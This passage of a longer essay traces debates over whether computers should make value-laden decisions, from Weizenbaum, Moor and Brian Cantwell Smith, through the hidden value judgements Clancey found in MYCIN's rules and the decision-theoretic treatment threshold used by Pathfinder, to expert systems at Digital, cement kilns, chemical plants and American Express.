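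Buchanan attacked the first premise. Justice sometimes requires treating people as anonymous, as when officials count votes or a speeding camera ignores a driver's manner. Weizenbaum had partly allowed for this in his answer to McCarthy, accepting that a surgeon needs some distance from a patient to cut. He asked only that the surgeon still see the patient as a whole person "somewhere in his inner being", and that nobody lead the patient to feel like an object. This answers the objection but makes the premise much weaker. A court could then let a program calculate part of a sentence if somebody involved still saw the defendant as a person.

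According to Buchanan, the argument taken to extremes would also make the worst human decision-maker preferable to the best program. He preferred to ask whether the person using a program understood the basis for its decisions and was able and willing to override it. A program becomes less dangerous if people can ask about its assumptions and follow its reasoning, which MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands were an attempt to allow. Buchanan's position in effect defends decision support, but the defence holds only while the person really can override the program.

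Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal to treat life as an object, and he trusted people to say no when an inner voice told them an act was wrong. Buchanan also objected to this, arguing that the public can't make informed decisions about research if scientists don't give reasons for stopping it. His objection exposes a real weakness in the book, because Weizenbaum opposed computers partly on the grounds that nobody can argue with their output, and the same is true of another person's inner voice. McCarthy similarly feared that vague moral statements attract people who want to act as priests. Weizenbaum said he meant the opposite, since he thought people needed no expert to tell them what was right.

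Weizenbaum never wrote a reply for the joint publication of the Stanford reviews. That September, he told Buchanan by e-mail that the review was "sufficiently deep" to need a carefully written answer, and that he would not find the time (Weizenbaum, 1976).

### Moor's test and a burglar's sentence

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, took up the question in "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?" (1979). He argued that nobody can settle in advance which kinds of decision to keep from computers. In his view, people should judge a computer's competence at a particular kind of decision by its record, as they would a person's, and consider the consequences of relying on it. If it decides better than the available people, that is a reason to use it. He made one exception for basic goals and values, and the priorities among them, which people should choose themselves.

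Lawyers were asking similar questions. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) used a computer judge as a thought experiment to test theories about how judges decide. The exercise is useful because anyone who says a program could not do a judge's work has to say what the judge does besides applying rules.

Suppose a court has convicted a 24-year-old man of burglary. It is his first offence, and he looks after his sick mother. The judge can send him to prison for a year or put him on probation. A program estimates a 20 per cent chance that he will commit another burglary within the year if he stays free, and over thousands of earlier cases its estimates have been more accurate than judges' estimates.

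By Moor's test, the court has good reason to use the estimate of 20 per cent, but the sentence also depends on how high a risk people think justifies a year in prison. The man gets probation if they set the line at 25 per cent and goes to prison if they set it at 15. Moor would leave people to set the line, because it depends on how bad they think a burglary is compared with a man losing a year of freedom. Once a legislature had set it, however, his test might allow the program to pass the sentence.

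Weizenbaum would object even then. The program might choose probation, as a human judge might, but it would do so because 20 is less than 25. Weizenbaum would presumably say that the man is entitled to be sentenced by someone who knows what it is to be ashamed, to lose a year of one's life, or to leave a sick parent alone.

Moor's test works well for the risk estimate but much less well for the sentence, because nobody can fully check whether past sentences were correct. The court can find out whether people who stayed free burgled again, but no later event will show whether the man deserved a year in prison or whether the judge gave his mother's illness the right weight. One could check whether the program agrees with experienced judges, but MYCIN's evaluators had already found how much experts disagree. A program that matched the judges would also copy whatever values they had applied.

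It is also unclear how much Moor's exception covers. If "basic" values are only the broad aims of sentencing, such as protecting the public, a legislature can state them in a paragraph and leave almost everything else to the program. But if they include how much a sick mother should count, people have to make value-laden choices in a large share of individual cases, unless they are willing to fix the answer for everyone in advance.

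Weizenbaum's position is harder to defend when applied to real judges. A judge may have ten minutes for the case, barely look up from the file, and be harsher on young men from a certain part of town. This judge seems to offer no understanding that would be lost with a program, and the burglar might well prefer the program. Weizenbaum could reply that a bad judge can at least be blamed, but a court could also name a person to answer for the program under Kuipers's rule that a human is responsible for any act of a machine until someone knows what it would mean for a machine to take responsibility.

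Weizenbaum's remaining claim is that the man is owed a decision made by a person who understands him. Evidence that a computer decides accurately can't refute this claim, but Weizenbaum did little to prove it. It will probably convince people who see punishment as a community holding one of its members to account, but probably not those who see it mainly as a way of preventing crime. They could fairly ask how many extra burglaries people should accept to uphold the principle.

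### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), written after programs had begun to learn from very large numbers of examples. Reckoning is calculation, which he thought computers already did extremely well. Judgement is deliberate thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. Someone with judgement cares whether their beliefs are true of the world and gives them up when they turn out to be wrong.

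Suppose the court's file in the burglary case lists the man as having no fixed address, which raises his estimated risk. A program that only reckons will use the entry. A judge who cares about the man it describes may ask where he sleeps, and learn that he gave up his flat to move in with his mother. Smith's distinction also fits the case in which MYCIN accepted a man as the source of amniotic fluid, since the program did not understand that its entries described a person.

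Smith improves on Weizenbaum in one respect, because he explains what computers lack without requiring a judge to have had a human childhood. He did not rule out that people might one day build a machine with judgement, but he thought existing systems did not have it and the methods of the time were not leading to it. He worried that people would use reckoning systems for work that needs judgement, or be so impressed by them that they came to expect only reckoning from one another.

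It is hard to tell the two apart from outside. A program could learn to ask about missing addresses, and later experiments with language models as judges make such a program easy to imagine. Smith would say that it could ask the question without caring about the answer, but a court can observe only the question. Lederberg had made the same complaint in 1976, saying that Weizenbaum's criticism did little to help anyone recognise true understanding by an objective criterion. Smith's argument also depends on machines lacking judgement. If a machine acquired judgement in his sense, his objection to letting it sentence the burglar would largely disappear, but the claim that people are owed a human judge would remain.

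Recent writing on Weizenbaum puts more emphasis on the moral and political side of his argument. *Judging Computation* proposes using "uncomputable" for problems that a society considers inappropriate for computers, even if computers could solve them. This fits Weizenbaum's conclusion better than a claim about technical limits does, but it gives a society that disagrees about sentencing no way to settle the matter. The essay also argues that systems such as ChatGPT do not exercise judgement because their output results from a cascade of logical functions. That argument does not establish its conclusion, since a brain's output also results from many small events that are not themselves judgements.

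The German computer scientist Fuchs-Kittowski, who knew Weizenbaum, reports in the memoir *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (2023) that Weizenbaum often described himself as a critic of society rather than of AI. Fuchs-Kittowski's own case for human judgement relies heavily on what computers cannot do, such as feel or create anything fundamentally new. It therefore depends on the part of the argument that better machines are most likely to weaken.

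He also records the minimum rule that Weizenbaum proposed for computer scientists at a conference in 1979: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy had said much the same in his review, and Weizenbaum had agreed with him. The rule covers secret bombing and mass surveillance, but it doesn't settle whether computers should do therapy or sentencing, because both men thought people should sometimes do these.

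## Value judgements found inside MYCIN's rules, 1979–1991

MYCIN's builders had hoped that students could learn from its rules. By 1979 William Clancey, one of the team, had written GUIDON, a program that used the rules to tutor medical students on real cases. He was surprised to find that MYCIN's explanations helped students very little, and he went back over the rules to find out why. They left out much of the medical theory behind them, and some also depended on unwritten judgements about which outcomes are worse than others.

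### Reasons that nobody recorded

Clancey sorted the rules by what would justify them. Some identify an organism by its properties. Some follow from a definition. For example, a patient who swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly has not had an adequate dose. Others state common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant. A student needs only a short explanation of any of these. Causal rules, which link a disease to something that led to it or that it produces, are harder to explain because they make sense only to someone who knows how the disease develops.

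The rules also did not show why each condition was included. One rule applies to patients with bacterial meningitis who are over 17 and alcoholic. Alcoholism makes certain infections more likely, but the age condition has nothing to do with meningitis; the rule's author added it so that the program would not ask whether a small child drinks. Both conditions look the same in the rule, so a student could easily conclude that the bacteria affect adults differently.

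When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not describing steps they normally went through. Clancey argued that experts stop thinking about the intermediate steps because these hardly vary from one patient to the next. An expert may therefore be able to state a rule perfectly well while his reasons for it remain tacit. When Clancey reorganised the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to work out what they had meant.

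None of this stopped MYCIN from performing well on ordinary cases, but it mattered when circumstances changed. *Coccidioides*, a fungus that can cause meningitis, lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, and doctors used to suspect it in people who had been there. Then cases appeared around San Francisco, and newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus to the city. A doctor who knew why a trip to the valley was dangerous could make sense of these cases, unlike a program that held only the link between the trip and the disease.

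### Tetracycline and children's teeth

Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He filled in the reasoning behind it. Tetracycline, an antibiotic, binds to growing bones and teeth, which permanently discolours the teeth. This is an undesirable change in the body, so doctors should not give the drug to young children.

The steps up to the discoloured teeth are chemistry and biology, and experiments can test them. "Undesirable" is a value premise in Simon's sense. Discolouration alone doesn't stop a tooth from chewing. The child suffers mainly because other people will notice the teeth for decades, so Clancey lists blackened teeth among the rule's "social ramifications". He rightly adds that nobody feels the need to ask why people don't want black teeth. The judgement is easy to miss partly because people rarely state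 a value that everyone around them shares, and over time they mistake it for a medical fact.

He found the same pattern in most of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic. Nausea, diarrhoea and sensitivity to light all counted as undesirable changes. But these effects differ greatly in severity and duration, and a rule consisting only of "don't prescribe" doesn't show how much harm it is meant to prevent.

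The omission matters only when the value conflicts with another. Clancey points out that the infection might kill a child, while stained teeth won't. A doctor who knows the rule's purpose may therefore decide to prescribe the drug despite the staining. In the form Clancey gives, the rule includes only the patient's age and the drug, so a program that applied it would rule out tetracycline for a dying child just as it would for one with a mild infection.

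The rule could have included an exception for children in danger who have no equally good alternative. This would have been a clear improvement, but someone would still have had to decide how much danger justified the exception and how much worse the alternative had to be. Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that can kill within days, is a real example. Doctors now recommend treating it with doxycycline, a newer tetracycline, at any age.

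The factual part of the rule has also turned out to be too broad. In 2015 Todd and colleagues reported on 58 children who had taken short courses of doxycycline before they were eight, and found no visible staining. This removes most of the reason to expect stained teeth from this drug, though it doesn't affect the judgement that stained teeth are bad. Someone with the whole chain of reasoning could see which step had failed, whereas someone with only the rule would have to choose between keeping it and throwing it out.

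### Two judgements in one number

Clancey reports that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits. The numbers reflected both how closely a finding was associated with an organism and how important it was to consider that organism when choosing treatment.

Suppose that, among patients with a certain finding, 30 per cent have an organism that does little harm if treatment starts a few days late, and 5 per cent have one that kills within a day. An expert might give both organisms a certainty factor of 0.3, and the program's advice might be sensible in both cases. But a student who read the rules would think the two equally likely, and a statistician who lowered the second number to match hospital records would remove a precaution the expert had included on purpose.

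MYCIN's design probably encouraged this. It applied the same cut-off of 0.2 to every organism, and experts had no separate place to enter how deadly an organism was. Raising the certainty factor was therefore an obvious way to make the program account for a rare but deadly one.

The procedure that chose the drugs contained more visible value judgements. Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* lists the factors it considered for each organism: how well a drug worked, how toxic it was, whether the patient was already taking it, and whether doctors wanted to reserve it for more serious diseases. Rules then ranked the drugs as first, second or third choices. The program tried combinations in a fixed order, starting with one first-choice drug, then two, then a first-choice drug with a second-choice one, then a first-choice drug with a third-choice one. If covering every organism would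 have taken three or more drugs, the program could leave out the less likely organisms.

This order settles several trade-offs. A single first-choice drug that covers the likely organisms always ranks ahead of two drugs, even if the second would add almost no side effects. Leaving out an unlikely organism adds a small risk of a missed infection but reduces toxicity, interactions and cost. Reserving a drug presumably keeps bacteria from becoming resistant to it, but today's patient may get a slightly worse drug for the benefit of strangers who fall ill later. Infection specialists can estimate how fast resistance spreads, but they don't learn from their training how much one patient should give up for others.

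A doctor could see some of these criteria. MYCIN's explanation for choosing a drug could show, for instance, that the drug was part of the smallest combination that covered all the organisms. Clancey writes that the team rejected mathematical methods, such as scoring formulas and Bayesian analysis, because they wanted to use judgements that doctors could supply and would recognise. The drawback was that doctors could see that the number of drugs mattered but not how much.

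### The treatment threshold

Decision theory separates the two judgements by expressing one as a probability and the other as a utility. *Decision Theory in Medicine* describes the usual starting point, a table that sets the possible actions against the states of the world that determine each action's outcome. For a doctor who must either treat a possible disease now or leave it alone, the table has four outcomes.

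| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Sick and treated | Healthy and treated needlessly |
| Don't treat | Sick and untreated | Healthy and left alone |

Let *B* be the benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning the utility of being sick and treated minus the utility of being sick and untreated. Let *H* be the harm of treating a healthy one, meaning the utility of being left alone minus the utility of needless treatment. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment has a chance *p* of gaining *B* and a chance 1 − *p* of losing *H*. It is worth giving when

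*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, and therefore

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it to doctors in 1975. The threshold has the same form as the formula for how many cakes a baker should make, because the doctor and the baker both have to balance two kinds of mistake.

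If *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. For a patient whose probability of disease is 0.20, treatment has an expected gain of 0.20 × 9 = 1.8 and an expected loss of 0.80 × 1 = 0.8, so the doctor should treat. Now suppose another patient with the same test results dreads the side effects and puts *H* at 3. The threshold rises to 3/12, or 0.25, and the expected loss rises to 2.4, so the doctor should not treat, even though neither patient has misjudged the evidence.

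The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so the patient doesn't need to put an absolute value on either. The patient only has to say how many times worse it would be to miss the disease than to be treated unnecessarily. A ratio of nine gives a threshold of 0.10, and a ratio of three gives 0.25. MYCIN's cut-off of 0.2, read as a probability, would suit only a ratio of four. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so the comparison is loose, but no single cut-off could have been right for both a lethal organism and a harmless one.

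The threshold also suggests how to investigate why the specialists in MYCIN's blind evaluation disagreed over adding a second drug to penicillin. An interviewer could have asked each specialist how likely penicillin was to fail and, separately, how much worse a failure would be than needless exposure to the second drug. Laboratory records could help settle differences over the first question, but the specialists had no more authority than the patient on the second.

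In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics* (1986), Langlotz, Shortliffe (MYCIN's founder) and Fagan applied decision theory to a single MYCIN rule, using an automated tool to do the calculations and draw the plots. They argued that such analyses would help expert systems justify their decisions.

The decision tree for the tetracycline rule starts with a choice between tetracycline and another drug. With either, the child survives or dies, and a child who survives on tetracycline may have stained teeth. Survival with normal teeth has a utility of 1, and death has a utility of 0. Suppose half the children who take tetracycline end up with stained teeth, and the parents consider this as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so that survival with stained teeth has a utility of 0.999. The risk of staining then lowers the expected utility of tetracycline by about 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The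 parents should prefer it to the other drug only if it improves the child's chance of survival by more than about 1 in 2,000.

Parents who consider stained teeth only as bad as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death should want tetracycline if it improves their child's chance of survival by more than about 1 in 20,000. If the improvement is 1 in 5,000, they should break the rule and the other family should follow it. Both families' thresholds are so small, however, that almost any real advantage in saving the child's life would outweigh the staining. The rule is therefore sound mainly because another drug usually works just as well, a fact that neither the rule nor Clancey's chain of reasons includes.

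### Probabilities from experts, utilities from patients

Decision analysts turned this separation into a general proposal for expert systems. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz call their strategy "divide and conquer". The builder asks how likely the relevant events are and how desirable the outcomes would be, instead of asking an expert which decision is best. The program then combines the answers. This breaks one hard judgement into several easier ones, but Henrion and his colleagues stress that it does not remove subjective judgement, because most of the probabilities are still an expert's opinion.

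Their example is a patient with heart disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery. They draw the problem as an influence diagram, in which circles stand for uncertain events such as a heart attack, rectangles for decisions, and a diamond for the value of the result. Arrows run into the diamond from the patient's length of life, quality of life and costs, and the diamond represents how one patient trades these off. For a patient who would give up two years of life to be free of chest pain, the doctor could change the diamond without changing the probabilities.

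Using separate numbers also improves the factual judgements. Henrion and colleagues point out that MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally common before it had any evidence, though diseases often differ in frequency by many orders of magnitude. For example, glandular fever (mononucleosis) and Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, can look similar in a lymph node sample, but glandular fever is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is relatively rare. A doctor who forgets this difference will diagnose cancer too often.

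Medical programs used probability and utilities in the 1960s, before MYCIN. Many AI researchers gave up the approach in the 1970s because it seemed to need too many numbers and because the early programs assumed, for simplicity, that symptoms were independent of one another once the disease was known. By the late 1980s, diagrams showing which variables depended on which had made larger programs practical.

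Pathfinder was among the most ambitious of them. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. To show why pathologists needed help, *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a large study of lymphoma in which specialists had to change up to 65 per cent of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, and its latest version held over 14,000 probabilities, most of them the opinions of one expert, Bharat Nathwani.

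For every pair of diseases, the program also needed a utility for having one and being diagnosed with the other. Heckerman and colleagues argued that these utilities should be the patient's, because a pathologist only provides information. Suppose the tissue suggests a 0.9 probability of glandular fever and 0.1 of Hodgkin's disease. Waiting for clearer signs lowers the chance of long-term survival if it is cancer, but the treatment is painful and debilitating. By the threshold formula, the patient should start treatment now only if the benefit of treating Hodgkin's disease early is more than nine times the harm of needless treatment, and patients can reasonably disagree about whether it is.

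In practice the builders used Nathwani's utilities, because questioning every patient would have taken too long and cost too much. To put small and large harms on one scale, they asked what he would pay to avoid various small risks of death. His answers came to about $20 for each one-in-a-million chance. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics were as bad as a five-in-a-million chance of death, which gave them a utility of 0.999995. For grave outcomes, they asked him to imagine that he had Hodgkin's disease and had been misdiagnosed, and that a magic pill would either cure him or kill him painlessly. They measured how bad the outcome was by the highest risk of death at which he would still take the pill.

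Pathfinder's builders did not let it recommend a diagnosis, because they found that its choice could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's. Using one man's preferences to choose a diagnosis would have been hard to defend. Instead, Pathfinder displayed the probability of each disease and recommended which feature to look at next. The builders hoped that pathologists would start to report uncertainty in the same way, and that one day patients and all their doctors would work from a shared model of the decision.

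Recommending the next observation still requires utilities, because the program must compare the value of a better diagnosis with the cost of the observation. When the builders informally tried a much cruder set of utilities, which counted only confusions between benign and malignant diseases as mistakes and treated them all as equally bad, Pathfinder's recommendations were often similar. This is reasonable support for letting the program give such advice, but the recommendations may not always have been similar, and the builders changed the utilities of a wrong diagnosis, not the price of a test. At Nathwani's rate, a $400 test is as bad as a 20-in-a-million risk of death. For someone who would pay only $2 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, it is as bad as a 200-in-a-million risk. A test might therefore be worth having for a well-paid pathologist but not for a poorer patient.

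Patients' utilities are also harder to obtain than the formula suggests. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent when the figures gave the number of people who survived each treatment, and by 44 per cent when the same figures gave the number who died. People whose preferences shift with the wording may have no settled ratio of *B* to *H* to record. If so, the doctor who asks the question helps to create the answer, which restores some of the expert's influence.

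Better advice was not necessarily easier to explain. A doctor could follow MYCIN's chain of rules fairly easily, even without the reasons for them. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, noted that it was difficult for programs to explain decision-theoretic advice without mathematics, although human analysts managed it. They wrote a program to explain such advice in words. These explanations matter because a patient can't easily correct the advice if she can't tell which of her preferences decided it.

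### Rudner, Jeffrey and the pathologist's report

Pathfinder's builders had, in effect, taken sides in a philosophical dispute from the 1950s. In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot leave values to other people:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
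3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence before declaring the drug safe than before approving the buckles.

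Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by denying the first premise. He argued that scientists need only say how probable a hypothesis is, and that people who have to act can combine the probability with their own values. He added that a scientist could not sensibly choose one standard of acceptance, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to monkeys but not to children.

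For a case like Hodgkin's disease, Jeffrey's advice is clearly better than the usual practice. A pathologist who writes "glandular fever" on the report has applied a threshold on the patient's behalf, probably without noticing. A report that gives glandular fever a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's disease 0.1 is useful both to a patient who would start treatment for Hodgkin's at 0.05 and to one who would wait until 0.30. It leaves the choice open, though a surgeon may still apply his own threshold instead of the patient's.

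Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1 has accepted the further hypothesis that the probability is 0.1, and must again decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief in something is different from accepting a claim about that degree of belief. This seems right, since a bettor can offer odds on a horse without first settling what the correct odds are. Pathfinder doesn't undermine Jeffrey's position either. It uses utilities to decide when to stop collecting evidence, but the probability can still be a fair summary of the evidence the pathologist has collected.

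Later writers looked for value judgements in the steps before anyone assigns a probability. Heather Douglas (2000) discussed a study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Other pathologists later examined the same slides and counted different numbers of cancers. Some of the difference came from changes in the accepted criteria, but some slides were borderline, and pathologists had to classify them as cancerous or benign. Calling every borderline slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than calling every one benign.

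Pathfinder's users had to make similar judgements. Heckerman and colleagues describe a sample consultation in which the user reports that one type of cell is "prominent" rather than "present", which leaves the early phase of AIDS as the only possible disease. On a borderline slide, a pathologist might choose "prominent" for fear of missing AIDS. Jeffrey's approach can handle part of this problem. The pathologist could report a 60 per cent chance that the cells are prominent, though few would want to do this for 130 features, and Jeffrey later worked out a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain observations.

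Builders face a more serious problem when they choose what to put in the model. Henrion and colleagues advise them to add a detail only if it is likely to change the recommended decision. This is sensible, because no model can include everything, but whether a detail changes the decision depends on the utilities. Suppose two forms of a disease call for treatments that differ only in their effect on fertility. A builder who works from the preferences of a man with grown-up children may merge the two forms. A young woman who later uses the program can enter how much she wants children, but her answer will change nothing, because the program has no separate probabilities for the two forms. In a related argument about climate models, Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg claimed in 2010 that the probabilities a model produces depend partly on which variables its builders considered most important to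 get right.

These objections show that the probabilities are not completely free of values, but some objections weaken the separation more than others. If a pathologist's caution moves a probability from 0.08 to 0.12, the advice changes for a patient whose threshold is 0.10 but not for patients whose thresholds are 0.02 or 0.40, and patients may well differ by that much. In such cases, two imperfect numbers are far better than one certainty factor that nobody can take apart. The merged diseases are a worse failure, because the utilities a patient supplies afterwards cannot restore a distinction that the builder left out. To avoid this, builders would have to ask patients what matters to them before deciding which probabilities to collect from the expert.

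## Expert systems in companies, plants and hospitals, 1980–1995

Companies that adopted expert systems in the 1980s mostly chose easier tasks than treating infections. They could often check whether the program's answer was right, and where the answer depended on weighing outcomes, they usually had the authority to decide how much each outcome counted. The systems still differed a good deal in how much they left to people.

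### Configuring computers at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers put together a VAX computer from about 400 kinds of component. A typical system had around 90 components, and most orders were one of a kind. Technical editors checked each order for missing or mismatched parts and worked out where everything would go. After failing three times to automate this work with ordinary programming, Digital turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. He called his program R1, and Digital later called it XCON.

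As McDermott (1981) explains in *The Formative Years*, XCON kept a description of the order and the partly assembled computer in its working memory. On each cycle it found the rules whose conditions matched this description and applied one of them. If two rules matched and one covered a more specific situation, it chose that one. The rule's action changed the description, so different rules matched on the next cycle. XCON worked forward from the order, whereas MYCIN had mostly worked backward from a goal.

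One of its rules concerned a circuit board for connecting terminals. The rule applied when the program had chosen this board to install next, had found a rack with enough free slots of the right type, and had not yet assigned the board space on the computer's connection panel. It then triggered a check for room on the panel, which other rules carried out. An order typically took about 1,000 such steps.

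Configuring a computer order is almost entirely a matter of fact. A board needs a certain number of slots, and it either fits or doesn't. The customer had already decided what the computer was for, although XCON could add a necessary part that was missing from the order. When several layouts would work equally well, the editors could choose among them, but the choice didn't involve values. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe XCON's more uniform layouts as an unexpected benefit, because Digital could tune its factory to them.

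Digital could say what a correct configuration was, but nobody could write down all the steps for producing one. McDermott learned the basics from a Digital engineer and two manuals, then wrote a program with about 250 rules, enough to configure simple orders. He showed its output to experts, and discussing each mistake they found usually produced several new rules. After five months the program had about 750 rules, about 500 of them for special cases.

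In late 1979 six experts checked the program's configurations of 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a finer level of detail than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the program after each batch of ten orders, so these results don't give an error rate for any single version. Digital was satisfied that it could use the program "in place of human experts" and began using it regularly in January 1980.

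McDermott had reached this point with less than one person-year of work. According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital then put in over 50. By 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules. Roughly half the additions refined what it already did, and most of the others covered new types of computer. Digital also made a particular person responsible for each kind of error, such as a wrong component description or a missing rule. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen put the total at about 6,200 rules and expected around half of them to change every year.

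By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a university teaching page, says the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital $25 million a year. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) puts Digital's net gain from all its configuration programs at more than $40 million a year. These sums are hard to check because they depend on what Digital would have spent otherwise. Large savings are plausible, though, because customers paid only once their computers worked, and a single missing part could delay payment.

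XCON took over the editors' routine work, and the editors kept the unusual orders. Bobrow and colleagues, who worked at Xerox, say the editors were more productive and more satisfied, but cite no survey of editors. XCON also created a new job, because somebody had to keep changing the rules as Digital changed its products.

### Cement kilns and plant alarms

A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted, rotating tube in which a flame heats ground limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C. The raw material varies and takes hours to pass through, and engineers struggled to write equations good enough to control the kiln. Operators ran kilns by watching the glow of the material and a few instruments.

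A method for copying operators came from experiments on a laboratory steam engine. In "An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller" (1975), Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian of Queen Mary College, London, turned an operator's verbal rules into automatic control of the engine's pressure and speed. They had meant to study how a person might interact with a controller that learned, but the verbal rules worked so much better than expected that they reported on those instead.

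They used fuzzy sets, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. In fuzzy logic a temperature can be "slightly low" to any degree from 0 to 1, whereas ordinary logic allows only yes or no. The controller's response therefore changes smoothly instead of jumping at a boundary.

Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard, of the Danish cement machinery maker F. L. Smidth, applied the method to kilns in the late 1970s. They drew on rules from a handbook for kiln operators. A rule of this kind might read:

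IF the burning zone is slightly cold and the oxygen level is normal, THEN increase the fuel a little.

Suppose the burning zone is at 1,430 °C. The engineers have defined the categories so that this temperature counts as "slightly cold" to degree 0.8 and "about right" to degree 0.2. The oxygen reading counts as "normal" to degree 0.6. Both of the rule's conditions have to hold, so the rule applies with the smaller of the two strengths, 0.6. Another rule leaves the fuel alone when the burning zone is about right and the oxygen is normal, and it applies with strength 0.2. If "a little" means 2 per cent, a simple way of combining the rules is to take a weighted average:

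(0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.5

The controller therefore increases the fuel by 1.5 per cent. Mamdani and Assilian's own calculation was more complicated, because each of their rules gave a fuzzy range of settings instead of a single number.

The definition of "about right" involves a trade-off that isn't stated in the rule. A kiln that runs too cold makes poor cement, while one that runs too hot wastes fuel and wears out its brick lining. An operator whose manager complains about bad cement but never shows him the fuel bill has a good reason to run the kiln hot. Engineers who copy his rules also copy that preference. They could change it without rewording the rules, by lowering the range that counts as "about right" by 10 °C.

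F. L. Smidth reported steadier running and slightly lower fuel use than under manual control, though it sold the controllers. The controller changed the fuel and other settings itself, as refinery computers did under supervisory control. People still chose the quality targets and took over when something unusual happened.

ESCORT, a program for chemical plants, left control of the plant to the operator. In *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Kingston (1989) writes that an alarm may sound every three or four minutes in a fairly sophisticated plant, and that about 80 per cent of alarms are false or result from faults elsewhere. ESCORT used a model of the plant to work out which alarms pointed to real faults. It then listed the faults in order of urgency, using priorities taken from experienced operators. BP was installing it at Grangemouth in Scotland.

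Finding a fault is a factual matter, but ranking faults is only partly factual. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a small leak that might injure someone should rank above a failing pump that will halt production. The operator could ignore ESCORT's ranking, but someone facing a new alarm every few minutes has little time to reconsider it.

### Credit decisions at American Express

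American Express's ordinary computers approved most card charges automatically and referred the rest to a human authoriser, for instance when the size or number of charges suggested fraud. In the late 1980s the company introduced the Authorizer's Assistant, which collected the cardholder's records and suggested polite questions for the authoriser to ask by telephone. It then recommended whether to approve the charge and cited company policy to justify its conclusions.

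The authoriser could make two kinds of mistake. Approving a bad charge loses money, and refusing a good one embarrasses a customer who may take their business elsewhere. If *L* is the loss from a bad charge and *D* is the cost of refusing a good one, the company should refuse when the probability that the charge is bad exceeds

*D* / (*D* + *L*)

The treatment threshold applies here too. Suppose someone wants to spend $1,000, and the company would lose all of it if the charge were bad. If offending a good customer costs the company $250, it should refuse the charge when the probability that it is bad is above 0.20. If offending the customer costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.50. The company should therefore refuse a charge with a 30 per cent chance of being bad in the first case but approve it in the second.

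Published descriptions of the Authorizer's Assistant don't mention an explicit threshold like this. The balance came from company policy, which Kingston says changed several times during development, and from the habits of the experienced authorisers whose knowledge the builders encoded. Those habits presumably settled whatever the managers' written policy didn't cover. Emerj, a market research firm, later described a strategy department at the company that sets the thresholds for its fraud models by balancing the probability of fraud against the customer's experience.

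American Express was entitled to decide how much of its own money to risk on fraud. But a customer who can't pay a hotel bill abroad also suffers, and the formula includes that harm only to the extent that it costs the company money.

Kingston reports that the program authorised 96.5 per cent of transactions correctly in tests, compared with an average of 85 per cent for people, and was usually much faster. However, the meaning of "correctly" is not obvious. A company can see whether a customer pays an approved charge, but not whether the customer would have paid a refused one, so the standard for refusals must have rested at least partly on policy or on other experts' opinions.

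The program also missed things that an authoriser might notice. It could not infer anything from the shop's name or make allowances for a customer who said that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. Whether an authoriser should make such allowances depends on how the company weighs compassion against consistency, but he could make them only if the case reached him.

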